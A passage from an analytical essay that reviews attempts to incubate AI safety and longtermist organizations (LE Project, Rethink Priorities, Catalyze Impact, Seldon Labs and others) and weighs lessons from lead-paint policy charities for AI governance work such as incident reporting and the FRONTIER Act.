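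The matchmaking pilot suggests that finding ideas was a more immediate problem than finding candidates. The team found some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialists, but ran out of usable ideas. However, candidates often look better before anyone has assessed them, and the pilot reached the assessment stage only once.

The staff advised their successors to set up several separate programmes, each covering one area and run by people with experience in it, rather than a general incubator or a Y Combinator for longtermists. They estimated that there were only hundreds of potential founders, compared with tens of thousands in the technology industry. A badly run project on AI or pandemics might also increase the danger, whereas a failed start-up loses its investors' money. Funders therefore preferred short grants with frequent checks.

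### Too little entrepreneurship, or too few entrepreneurs

The main criticism came from a forum user, An1lam, who had discussed the project with another reader. An1lam thought the project put too little emphasis on entrepreneurship and ended up resembling the effective altruism movement's usual research and strategic thinking. An1lam wanted it to follow start-ups more closely by giving users an early version and continuing to change it. An1lam also thought it was too strict to want experience in both fields. Nick Bostrom, for example, had not founded an institute before he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If plenty of experienced founders existed, there would also be less need for an incubator. An1lam suggested that funders back projects, or a portfolio of projects, with positive expected value instead of avoiding everything that might do harm.

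Leung agreed that a field can grow without many experienced people. She said the team had meant that few people were ready to found something substantial straight away. She wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about possible harm, and expected most funders to support a risky project if its expected value was high and the founder had taken reasonable precautions. The fellowship had used start-up materials, and some of its advisers were experienced entrepreneurs. But she did not think the usual cycle of finding a product people want and then growing would suit most longtermist projects, which often get feedback very slowly. An1lam replied that the two agreed much more than they disagreed.

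An1lam has a point about how the project measured success. The fellowship's main result was a funding decision by four grantmakers, so it reflects their caution as well as the fellows' ability. A panel more willing to take risks might have funded four groups, and some of those might have done better than expected. Leung has the better argument about feedback, since a group that advises governments on AI has no sales figures to learn from.

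Neither addressed how much work it takes to develop a usable idea. CE's researchers do most of that work before the founders arrive. The LE Project expected its fellows to do it part-time, in ten weeks, while also deciding whether to become founders.

### Rethink Priorities ranks 300 ideas

Rethink Priorities started what became its Existential Security Team in 2022. At first the team looked for "megaprojects", which could absorb very large sums. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a major source of money for longtermist work, and the team turned to smaller projects. In *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented*, a team member asked forum users for ideas and said the team aimed to incubate two or three projects in 2023. When Rethink Priorities (2023) published the team's strategy in May 2023, the target was one new project by the end of October.

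The strategy included three experiments. The team would take worked-out ideas to possible founders, look for exceptional founders and find ideas to suit them, and employ one or two "founders in residence" for 3 to 12 months while they explored a field. In June the team narrowed its work to AI because most of its best ideas were about AI and growing public concern seemed to make progress on them easier.

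Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* explains how the team ranked its roughly 300 ideas, about 80% of which came from outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, a method CE also uses, spending about two minutes on each. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the criteria as potential impact, cost, the risk of doing harm, how easily a founder could run a pilot, and how neglected the area was. One or two people who worked in the relevant fields commented on the leading ideas. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning.

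The whole exercise took about 100 hours. Its first pass resembles CE's quick rating, but CE's final reports alone take at least 700 hours. Rethink Priorities presented its published list of 20 ideas as a starting point. It estimated about a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, so it expected to lose roughly eight of the 20.

Its five favourites were:

- directing skilled security staff to the leading AI companies
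- getting those companies to coordinate on safety
- preparing more people for careers in AI policy
- helping researchers move from making AI more capable to making it safer
- finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics

Some of these are closer to areas of work than to plans for an organization. For two of them, company coordination and AI policy careers, the team wanted only a few well-placed people to try. Another organization could make it harder for AI companies to coordinate, and a poor policy programme might damage the reputation of people working on AI safety. CE has similar worries about dual-use research, but most of its ideas carry much less risk if the founders are mediocre. For example, a badly run vaccination reminder service mainly wastes money.

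### From 19 ideas to one founding team

The team seriously considered 19 ideas and looked for founders for four of them. It ran a full search for only one, a programme to prepare students for careers in US AI policy. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for one full-time founder or two part-time ones, with a deadline of 25 September. It offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month, adjusted for hours, along with seed money, research help and operational support. An advisory committee would govern the project during its pilot, and the founders could later make it independent.

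Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph, who had founded a student nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law. They were to spend four to six months from January 2024 designing and running a pilot, according to *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* on Manifund, a website where donors fund such projects. A $25,000 grant covered venues and other expenses, and Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 for salaries and support.

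Renan Araujo, who made the grant, disclosed that he had been on the team that developed the idea and would help oversee the project, so the grant was not an outside endorsement. Manifund's page also listed a risk that CE's programme tries to reduce: the two founders, Joseph and Saxena, had never worked together. They met through a hiring process.

Ben Snodin, who led the team, published his reflections in December 2023, just before the founders started. Between April and December, the team had spent about 2.5 staff-years on incubation, plus 0.4 on an AI advocacy project that it had conceived and decided to run itself. He estimated that five people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year, the same rate of 2.5 staff-years per launch. AIM used about 1.2 staff-years per launch in the year to March 2025, even counting its employees' work on other programmes. The comparison is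 a little unfair to a team in its first year, but it gives no reason to think skipping the cohort saves work.

### Why Snodin's team stopped

The team nearly met its main target but still decided to stop looking for outside founders by default. Snodin's first reason was funding. Grantmakers were more sceptical of incubators than he had expected, set a higher bar and took a long time to decide, which affected the founders as well as the team. In a separate request, Rethink Priorities (2023) had sought money to employ a founder in residence for 12 months, but Snodin found such programmes very hard to fund, and the team never tried one. The team therefore couldn't offer experienced people much financial security, which may have kept them away.

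He also found AI harder than other long-term risks. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to strongly want to reduce the risk, because a project could easily do more harm than good. This ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, whom the team had hoped to recruit. Some ideas, such as a new line of research, needed only an existing organization willing to take them on. At least once, the team thought it had found a gap and then discovered that several groups were already working there.

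The third reason was that the pool of founders was weaker than Snodin had expected. Few candidates for the AI policy project knew much about careers in US policy. He had little confidence in this judgement because it came mostly from one search, for a short and modestly paid contract.

Snodin's doubts about the ranking matter most for anyone copying CE. He came to think that the weighted factor model was not the best choice, and that the team should have tried harder to understand what leading people in AI safety thought. When a reader asked why, he recalled that the scores had not differed much from the researchers' first impressions, and that the researchers had known too little about each project to score it well. A formula can't make up for that lack of knowledge, and two minutes is too short to learn much. CE's early scores have the same weakness, but its researchers can correct them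 later with trials, cost data and measures of disease, whereas the AI team had little data of that kind.

Leading insiders may share the same blind spots, but Snodin thought their knowledge outweighed the risk of relying on them. As an alternative, he suggested learning one area thoroughly, such as US AI policy, before choosing any ideas.

He advised people who want to start an incubator to get experience founding something first. He thought the ideal team would have expert knowledge, good access to funding and a record of starting organizations. He described his own team as fairly junior, with one to five years of experience in existential risk work. He expected funding for AI projects to be easier to find in one to two years.

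### What became of the projects

The AI policy project appears to have become the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works on law and policy. Granted AI, a database of grants, lists Vista as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities and names someone called Coby as the contact for prospective fellows. This is good circumstantial evidence, but not proof. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a grant of $846,265, more than 30 times the first grant for the pilot. If the two are the same, the team's only launch has raised money well, but this doesn't show how many of its students went on to work in policy or how many would have done so anyway.

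Snodin did not name the advocacy project that his team ran itself, so outsiders can't follow what happened to it. The team published some of its unused work, including Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* for a group to analyse scenarios for AI safety strategy.

Rethink Priorities also claimed a longer record of "launching and/or supporting" projects, naming Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA. Condor Camp, which looks for people in Brazil who could work on existential risk, began with a Rethink Priorities researcher, and its director credited Rethink Priorities with creating it. Team members had also co-founded Successif under an earlier name. But "launching and/or supporting" also covers handling accounts and payroll for an existing organization, which is very different from creating one.

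After 2023 the organization put more effort into that kind of support. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* reports that the organization sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including Apollo Research and Epoch, with expected spending of $6.45 million. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) counts nine sponsored projects in 2025. A reader of Snodin's post had recommended something similar, arguing that new AI projects could start more easily inside larger organizations with existing staff, money and a reputation. The sponsored projects are much bigger than the one the team incubated, but many would probably have existed with a different sponsor.

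### Few launches and few accounts

Other organizations tried to incubate AI safety projects in these years, with even fewer public results. *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (Yanni, 2023) asked who was doing this work. In reply, Savoie named Impact Academy among the organizations that were trying or had tried, and another forum user said that Nonlinear had been such a programme. Neither Savoie nor the other user said what the two organizations offered founders or what they had launched. The table therefore covers only the LE Project's two main pilots and the team at Rethink Priorities.

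| | LE fellowship, 2020 | LE matchmaking, 2021 | Existential Security Team, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the idea | The fellows | Staff, from existing lists | Staff, mostly from outside suggestions |
| Who supplied the founder | The fellows | Staff, by approaching people | Staff, through an open hiring process |
| Money available | Over $300,000, up to $100,000 per group | No amount reported | About $65,000 for the one project |
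| Organizations launched | None, but one solo research project | None | One, plus a project run by the team |
| Organizations alive today | None | None | Probably one |

With numbers this small, chance could easily have changed the results. If 30% of the groups in a fellowship like the LE Project's normally won funding and went ahead, a round of seven groups would still produce one project or none about a third of the time. Chance can't explain the whole gap between the fellowship and CE, where donors fund about 95% of the projects. But CE's donors already trust its research and selection, while the LE Project's panel was assessing a new programme, so the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the founders.

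Most of the explanations also come from the people who ran the programmes, who have some reason to blame a shortage of founders or money rather than their own decisions. Both teams were candid enough to question whether they had the right background. Their agreement about the founder pool is still weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because they recruited from the same small community and Snodin's team could read the earlier account before starting.

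Both efforts ended after about a year, which is very early to judge an incubator. A year after Savoie and his colleagues launched Charity Science Health, they had little more to show than that one young charity, and CE's first formal programme was still more than a year away.

Neither effort tried CE's whole method. The LE fellowship had a cohort but no researched ideas, and the matchmaking pilot had neither. Rethink Priorities did more research on its ideas, but it hired one pair of founders instead of letting a group of candidates work together and choose. Snodin listed a CE-style cohort among the promising approaches his team had not tested, and by then Catalyze Impact was preparing to try one.

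## Incubators built for AI safety since 2023

Catalyze Impact ran the kind of cohort that Snodin's team had not tried. Alexandra Bos started the organization in 2023, a year after she reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants in CE's selection process. When Catalyze Impact announced its plans, it said the programme would be similar to CE's but produce AI safety research organizations. By late 2026, at least half a dozen programmes were helping people start AI safety organizations, though most were too new to have results.

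### What Catalyze kept and what it changed

Catalyze Impact originally planned to bring up to 20 people together for three months, the first online and the other two in London. About half would be AI safety researchers or engineers, and the rest entrepreneurs or generalists. Much as CE's participants do, they would try out possible co-founders on joint assignments, learn skills such as fundraising and managing research, meet mentors, and finally pitch to a circle of donors.

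Catalyze's main change to CE's model was that the researchers would bring their own proposals for organizations, which staff would judge with help from a panel of outside experts with differing views. Catalyze budgeted $635,000, nearly half of it for participants' housing and stipends, with no line for researching ideas. CE's researchers have spent more than 1,200 hours researching ideas in a single round. A panel can reject weak proposals, but it can choose only among those that applicants bring, while CE starts with hundreds of ideas.

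Catalyze Impact accepted companies as well as nonprofits, so it set up two groups of funders, donors for the nonprofits and investors for the companies. It asked donors to be able to give at least $15,000 a year and investors to have at least $20,000 a year. It expected a nonprofit team to need $50,000 to $300,000. Reviewing a round would take 2 to 10 hours, as it does for CE's donors, but Catalyze's donors could also leave the decision to independent AI safety experts.

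Catalyze was short of money from the start. Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave it $15,000 to keep it running for three months. On Catalyze Impact's funding page, he wrote that he worried that Bos and one of her two colleagues had little experience founding organizations. He also thought there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new organizations, and recommended a small trial first. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000, half of what it had earlier considered the minimum for a reduced programme.

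Catalyze Impact cut the London phase of its pilot from two months to one. *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes an online phase in November and December 2024, followed by the London phase in January 2025. Applicants needed either a rough plan for an organization or a willingness to join someone who had such a plan. At the end of the online phase, participants would decide whether to commit to a partner, and staff would choose which teams went on to London.

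In a comment on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, a reader called Joe agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but said that helping people start them might not lead to that world. He argued that the organizations that are easiest to start tend to duplicate existing work, because the same funders and job market shape them. He also thought that founders with six months of funding can't risk an unusual approach, since their organization may close if it fails, and that two years of guaranteed funding would be more realistic. Catalyze said it would take this into account, but it was short of money itself and could hardly offer anyone two years of funding.

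Another reader feared that an AI safety organization might end up making AI more capable, as they believed the leading AI companies had. Catalyze answered that it would choose founders for their values, help them write protective charters and advise them on which investors to accept.

### Eleven organizations from one winter

More than 200 people applied, and eleven organizations took part. The table draws on the introductions that Catalyze Impact published in early 2025 and on later news from Bos and the founders. A dash in the last column doesn't mean the organization has closed.

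| Organization | Field | Founders | Money sought in early 2025 | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards on AI systems | 2 | $400,000 | Raised $15,000 from Catalyze's donors |
| Unnamed company | Automating safety research | 1 | $400,000 | Merged into Coordinal, which stopped work in 2026 |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | 1 | $100,000 | Merged into Coordinal, which stopped work in 2026 |
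| TamperSec | Hardware security | 1 | Up to $2 million | – |
| Netholabs | Brain emulation | 3 | No sum given | – |
| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers | 1 | $700,000 | – |
| Luthien | Controlling untrusted AI systems | 1 | $500,000 | Raised nearly $190,000 from Catalyze's donors |
| Live Theory | Research methods | 1 | $100,000–500,000 | – |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over long periods | 1 | $50,000–200,000 | – |
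| Aintelope | Safety methods inspired by biology | 2 | $475,000 | – |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | 2 | $264,000 | Callas, one of its founders, moved to a communications project with seed funding |

Seven of the eleven had a single founder, although co-founder matching was the part of CE's method that Catalyze copied most closely. One reason may be that Catalyze has no shared short list of ideas like CE's, so a researcher who brings a plan has to find someone who wants to spend years on it. Catalyze had hoped that at least 60% of participants would find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with them four months after it ended. Only 9 of the 16 founders it introduced had a partner at that point, and some of those pairs may have met beforehand.

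Catalyze did not create all the organizations either. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, with support from three other programmes and funders.

The founders also wanted more money than CE founders usually get. Of the ten organizations that named a sum, seven sought more than $200,000, the most CE's donors now give a new charity. In her report on the pilot, Bos singled out Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal as promising and said they had raised about $315,000 between them from members of the donor circle. That total is respectable for a new network, but Luthien received most of it.

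On average, participants thought the programme had brought their organization forward by about 11 months, and 85% of those who finished the London phase said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. They gave these answers soon after an intense shared experience, and nobody can know how long a task would have taken without help. Even if the estimate is right, 11 months is a modest share of a ten-year organization's life, though it would matter much more to people who think the critical period for AI safety will last only a few years.

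### What happened to Coordinal

Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau came to Catalyze separately, each planning to automate safety research. *Coordinal* (Mehta, 2026) describes in unusual detail how they became partners. Mehta chose the idea while applying, using a rough weighted factor model like CE's. A first partnership from the programme ended in late January 2025, and Mehta and Thibodeau then began working together as Coordinal Research.

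Coordinal's founders worked on applications to four grantmakers and won no grants. In April, a funder who had turned both of them down when they pitched at Catalyze got back in touch through a contact at a co-working space and agreed to invest. With some support from others, they had $125,000. Bos described Coordinal as a nonprofit that had secured $110,000 from members of the donor circle. The founders were undecided about its legal form for some time, which may explain part of the difference. Catalyze deserves some credit for the money in either case, because the founders first pitched to this funder there.

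The sum was close to what an average CE charity raises for its first year, but more than half had to cover computing and contractors. The rest would have paid two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for six months at most. Mehta came to think that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without giving them a real chance. A donor who copies CE's grant sizes for AI research could easily give too little.

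The founders split in October 2025. Mehta started again with another partner in November, but they parted in late January. Working alone, Mehta roughly tripled the system's score on a set of AI research tasks in a month, spending about $30,000 on computing. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, citing a lack of research experience, and Mehta wound Coordinal down.

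Some of the causes would be familiar to AIM. Mehta tried to do three jobs at once, showed the work to too few people and wished the splits had come sooner. Other causes have more to do with AI, as the big AI companies released tools that did much of what Coordinal's did, and a small team couldn't keep up. AIM's researchers would have asked at the start whether there was room for a new organization, though the answer may not have been obvious in early 2025.

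Mehta also thought it silly to estimate how much a project would reduce the risk of human extinction, and left such estimates out of applications. Mehta later thought it would probably have been better to make the numbers up. A reader replied that this was the wrong lesson, because invented numbers are too arbitrary to guide decisions.

In Bos's report, Mehta said it was impossible to imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. This is the strongest testimony Bos quotes about the programme's effect, but Coordinal lasted little more than a year.

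### From a cohort to individual support

In September 2025, Catalyze Impact promised in *Catalyze is hiring* to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. By March 2026, it was focusing instead on individual help with choosing a problem, finding a co-founder and raising money, along with a stipend, according to a copy of its website from that month in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Catalyze had by then incubated about 15 organizations, only about four more than in the pilot, and said most of them had raised at least $100,000.

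Individual support suits founders who arrive at different times with different plans. But Catalyze has to introduce them to possible partners one by one, and they lose the chance to work with several partners within a few weeks. If the change lasts, Catalyze will have lost the main feature that distinguished it from the LE Project's matchmaking and Snodin's search for founders.

### Programmes that divide the work differently

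Atlas Computing is closer to CE in one important respect, because its staff choose the problem. They look for one that nobody has taken on, work out who has a stake in it, draft milestones and find early funders before recruiting an expert to lead the work. AIM's specialist founder track follows nearly the same order, and Rethink Priorities tried something similar in 2023. Atlas's approach could test whether problems researched in advance attract good leaders in AI safety, but Atlas would need to publish how many organizations have started this way and what became of them.

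Seldon Labs, run by Esben Kran and Finn Metz, is a for-profit accelerator that invests in companies working on AI security and related tools. Founders bring their own companies, though Seldon publishes a list of the kinds it would like to see. The first batch, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, has raised over $10 million in total and won contracts with AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI.

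When a reader asked what difference Seldon had made, Kran said it was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the total. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, with keeping out an investor who might have ruined one company's mission, and with getting companies to write a public benefit into their legal form. These changes could matter more than the $565,000, but they are hard to value, and Kran was judging his own programme.

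Raising money is also better evidence of demand than of safety. Mehta and Thibodeau later joined another start-up accelerator with a safety track, and Mehta found that investors there mostly wanted security products. Seldon says one of its main risks is that companies will drift away from the most important safety problems. It planned a second batch of five to ten teams for January to April 2026.

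Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture fund. It helps start new projects and also makes grants and investments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names it among the backers of a £27 million alignment research programme. Anyone judging Halcyon as an incubator would have to separate the organizations it helped create from those it only funded.

The Generator Residency mainly develops people. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, held the first one from June to August 2026. They argued that the field's shortage of organizers and managers had become worse than its shortage of researchers. Research jobs often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often drew five or fewer. Residents spent the first few weeks writing their own project proposals and the rest of the summer carrying them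 out, with a budget and with advice from people who had run similar projects.

Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists projects including a workshop for professionals who want to change careers, an eight-day introduction to policy work in Washington, and a weekend for champion debaters. Several residents worked as assistants to the heads of new or existing organizations. One helped build a shared directory of job candidates, which is now the first big task of a new team at Kairos. Some of these projects may last, but few look like new organizations. Generator can still succeed by its own standard, because its target is for most residents who want a job to find a full-time one within a year.

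AIM also likes generalists, but it gives them an idea its researchers have already checked, while Generator expects them to come up with one in a few weeks. That is probably enough time to come up with an idea for a workshop, and if the workshop goes badly, the organizers can choose not to repeat it.

Austin Chen of Manifund started Surplus, an incubator for software companies, in the summer of 2026. Mox, a co-working space, hosts it. Manifund and Mox's *Surplus for massive public good* invited founders to work in San Francisco on tools that help people reason and cooperate, websites that explain important ideas to the public, or services for people in AI safety and similar fields. Manifund and Mox offered $100,000 for a stake of at least 5% and planned for about ten founders between late July and mid-October.

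Surplus prefers companies because paying customers quickly show founders whether their product is useful. Chen also expected AI safety nonprofits to soon have a lot of money to spend on services. He discussed the plan with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka opposes most incubators but tentatively favoured this one. He doubted that the public websites would find customers, since AI 2027, a widely read forecast he had worked on, had earned nothing. Chen agreed that this category would be the hardest to earn money from. At the time, he had raised none of the $1 million to $2 million he needed.

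### More money and more programmes

Snodin had expected funding for AI projects to become easier to find by 2025, and it now has for programmes that train and support people. Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and grew from three staff to twelve in 2026. Part of the money will pay for Kairos Labs, an incubator due to open in early 2027. Kairos thinks existing programmes neglect non-technical projects led by people who know the field well, and it plans to support such projects closely. One reader warned that Kairos was pursuing too many new directions at once.

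Constellation's earlier incubator offered office space, help with operations and access to its network. The programme replacing it is for founders who have already tested their idea and need staff, contacts and candid advice. Three to six teams will work in Constellation's building from January to July 2027. Constellation provides no curriculum or funding and takes no shares. It expects most teams to have money already and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

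Funders and training programmes are also looking for founders directly. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, and MATS has added a track for founders and people who build up the field.

The table compares the programmes' terms.

| Programme | Who supplies the idea | What founders get | Number so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Founders | Stipend, mentors, introductions to donors and investors | About 15 organizations |
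| Seldon Labs | Founders | An investment and three or four months of support | At least three companies |
| Atlas Computing | Staff choose the problem | A plan and early funders | – |
| Generator Residency | Residents | Stipend, housing and a project budget | 27 residents |
| Surplus | Founders | $100,000 for at least 5% of the company | About ten founders planned |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Founders | Office space, advice and introductions | First teams due in January 2027 |

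### Has any of them succeeded?

In 2026 Manifund wrote that there had not been a single successful incubator for AI safety, and wondered whether the approach was wrong for the field. It was considering instead having a talented founder join Manifund to work on a specific project that could later become independent. Manifund still went ahead with Surplus that summer, so it can't have thought the case against incubators was settled. Chen had also praised Seldon's founders for doing good work.

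The team did not define success. If it means raising money, Seldon's first batch has done well, although the companies might have raised most of it anyway. Before its pilot, Catalyze set itself a stricter test, which was that at least 30% of its organizations, or four out of eleven, should each raise more than $1 million within a year. Its statement in March 2026 that most had raised "6 or 7 figures" suggests that at least one had reached $1 million, but not that four had.

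Catalyze had also hoped for good research, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years, by early 2027. The target suits the cohort badly because organizations that protect whistleblowers or secure hardware could do excellent work without publishing papers.

A better standard would be whether an incubator has created an organization that does important safety work and would not otherwise have existed. Manifund's verdict looks right so far by this standard, because no incubator has shown publicly that it has done this. Some prominent safety organizations came from elsewhere. MATS, for example, says its alumni founded Apollo Research, but it has trained more than 630 people, so it had many more chances than Catalyze to produce a good founder.

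It is too early to conclude that incubators don't work in this field. If each of Catalyze's organizations had a one in 25 chance of becoming really important, in line with Savoie's guess for CE, there would be a 54% chance that none in a group of 15 did. Even if each had a one in ten chance, the chance of none would be about a fifth.

The organizations are also young. Catalyze's pilot ended in February 2025, less than two years ago. About two years after CE's first programme, CE's best result was probably LEEP's agreement with officials in Malawi. GiveWell made its $8.2 million grant to Fortify Health at least four years after that charity began. But AI safety founders may not have as long. Coordinal's early tools were out of date within about a year, and an evaluation that takes five years may come too late for a funder who has to decide now. Catalyze could shorten the wait by publishing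 what each of its 15 organizations has raised, produced and stopped doing.

Nobody has yet tried CE's full method in AI safety, which would mean spending a thousand hours choosing a few ideas and then offering them to a dozen carefully selected founders. Catalyze used a cohort but did not research the ideas. Atlas starts from a problem but recruits a leader directly, without letting a group of candidates try working together. Even a clear failure by all these programmes would therefore not show whether CE's method can work for AI safety.

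## What AI governance nonprofits can take from the policy charities

LEEP is the best evidence that a few people with a seed grant can change a country's rules. Governments accepted that lead paint was harmful, the remedy was known, opposition was weak, many countries still needed the work, and success was cheap to test. An AI governance nonprofit can check a policy against the same conditions before hiring anyone. Some AI policies meet them fairly well, but those policies tend to be less important.

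### Where the conditions hold

American politicians from both parties now accept that AI could do serious harm. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But people mean different things by harm. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says he is working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that voters seem angrier about data centres and jobs. By contrast, officials in Malawi needed only a laboratory result, because the link between lead and brain damage was already well established. Evaluators can test whether an AI model gives useful advice about weapons, but they can still only forecast the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster.

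Paint makers could also switch to lead-free ingredients that work equally well and have been in use for decades, according to LEEP's *Fact File*. AI has no such standard fix. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares American and foreign approaches to AI regulation up to June 2026. It finds some agreement on the broad outline of regulation but disagreement on definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

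The European Union's AI Act was the closest thing other countries had to a model. In 2026 the European Commission was trying to reverse some of the Act's protections as part of a wider push to deregulate. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) warns that this casts doubt on other countries' plans to follow the European model. The fund supports civil society groups and is not neutral, but a government would have good reason to wait before copying a law while the EU is rewriting it.

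AI governance nonprofits face much stronger opposition than LEEP did. AI super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is almost $1.2 million per seat, about six times the largest seed grant a CE charity can now expect. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its large donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

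This spending has not produced reliable results. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. American charities are not allowed to back candidates, so a nonprofit would work mainly with lawmakers' staff. It could also look for allies in the more cautious part of the industry.

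The number of places where a nonprofit can push for a policy depends heavily on the policy. According to Impactpool's *LEEP*, 55% of countries do not regulate lead paint, and rules on reporting AI incidents are probably rarer than lead paint rules. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the American ones are the obvious targets of any law on developing them. Advocates can try an idea in several US states first, but the federal proposals of 2026 would all override some state laws. If Congress passes a broad version, advocates will have only the federal government left to persuade.

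### Incident reporting for smaller governments

Helping smaller governments set up incident reporting is the AI task that most resembles LEEP's work. An AI incident might be a faulty medical recommendation or a voice-cloning scam. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in February 2025, offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, including its severity and the type of harm, and countries can adapt them to their own laws. According to the OECD, the group behind the framework had co-chairs from the European Commission and US government bodies, which should help with cautious officials. In 2025, JD Supra's *AI Watch* noted that it was unclear whether governments would adopt the criteria, so a charity might still make a difference.

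Its theory of change could follow LEEP's quite closely:

| Step | Lead paint | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Show the problem | Buy paint and test it | Collect local cases from courts, regulators and the press |
| Find a responsible agency | Agree on a plan for regulation | Agree on who will receive reports |
| Adopt a rule | A limit of 90 ppm | A reporting duty based on the OECD's criteria |
| Enforce it | Warn or fine manufacturers | Investigate reports and restrict unsafe systems |
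| Check the result | Buy paint again | Collect cases again and look for them in the official register |

The last step is hard to judge from the number of reports, because a rise from 10 to 50 a year could mean that AI is doing more harm or that companies are hiding less of it. A better measure is the share of independently discovered cases that also appear in the register. If the charity finds 40 cases each year, and the register includes four of them in the first year and 24 in the second, coverage has risen from 10% to 60%.

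The charity should also track what agencies do with the reports, because even a full register does little to make anyone safer if no official uses it. The Maternal Health Initiative similarly provided counselling that probably prevented few pregnancies.

A new law would be too ambitious a goal for the first year. By the end of 2024, about four years after it started, LEEP had agreed on plans for regulation with the agency in charge in 16 countries, and a year later only seven had adopted a limit with its support. A reasonable milestone would be for one agency to start accepting reports and investigate at least one serious case it would otherwise have missed. The charity should close if, after two years and attempts in three countries, no agency has changed a decision because of a report. It should also close if the OECD is persuading governments just as quickly without it.

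AI governance nonprofits would face a trade-off in choosing countries. LEEP has found governments in upper-middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Türkiye more bureaucratic, and progress there slower and less certain. Poorer countries may act sooner, but they probably have fewer AI systems in hospitals, banks and public offices. LEEP has also found that modest grants can help win officials' support, but it gave government agencies and partner groups a total of $870,000 in 2025, several times the first-year budget of a typical CE charity.

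A more serious doubt is that the work may not do enough good. A charity that spends $150,000 would have to avert 1,500 DALYs to meet AIM's usual threshold of around $100 per DALY, which is equivalent to preventing 50 deaths that would each have come 30 years early. A small country's register that mostly records scams and unfair decisions may never achieve that. A better argument for registers is that many countries using the same format might spot a dangerous fault in a widely used model early, but a pilot in one country can't test this.

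### A contested law in Washington

A federal law on advanced AI could matter much more than lead paint regulation, but it has few of the same advantages. Companies are writing their own remedies. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a full federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

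That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered safety reports, incident reporting, outside verification and whistleblower protection, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More Light, from Catalyze's first cohort, works on whistleblower protection. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

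The two representatives revised the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government, and the largest would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to let the government stop the release of models it judges unsafe. The main dispute was over who should run the safety tests.

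Two founders with a seed grant can't expect to decide whether any of this passes, but they could try to improve one technical provision that few others are working on, such as the definition of a critical safety incident. They would have to write better wording and persuade a sponsor's staff to use it, and the wording would have to stay in the bill until it became law. Regulators would then have to enforce it well enough to catch a danger they would otherwise have missed. If there were a 30% chance each that the sponsor accepted the wording, that it stayed in the bill and that the bill passed, the wording would have about a 3% chance of becoming law. That might still be worth the money, but any estimate of the work's value would depend almost entirely on a guess about the stakes, much as AIM's model of antibiotics advocacy did.

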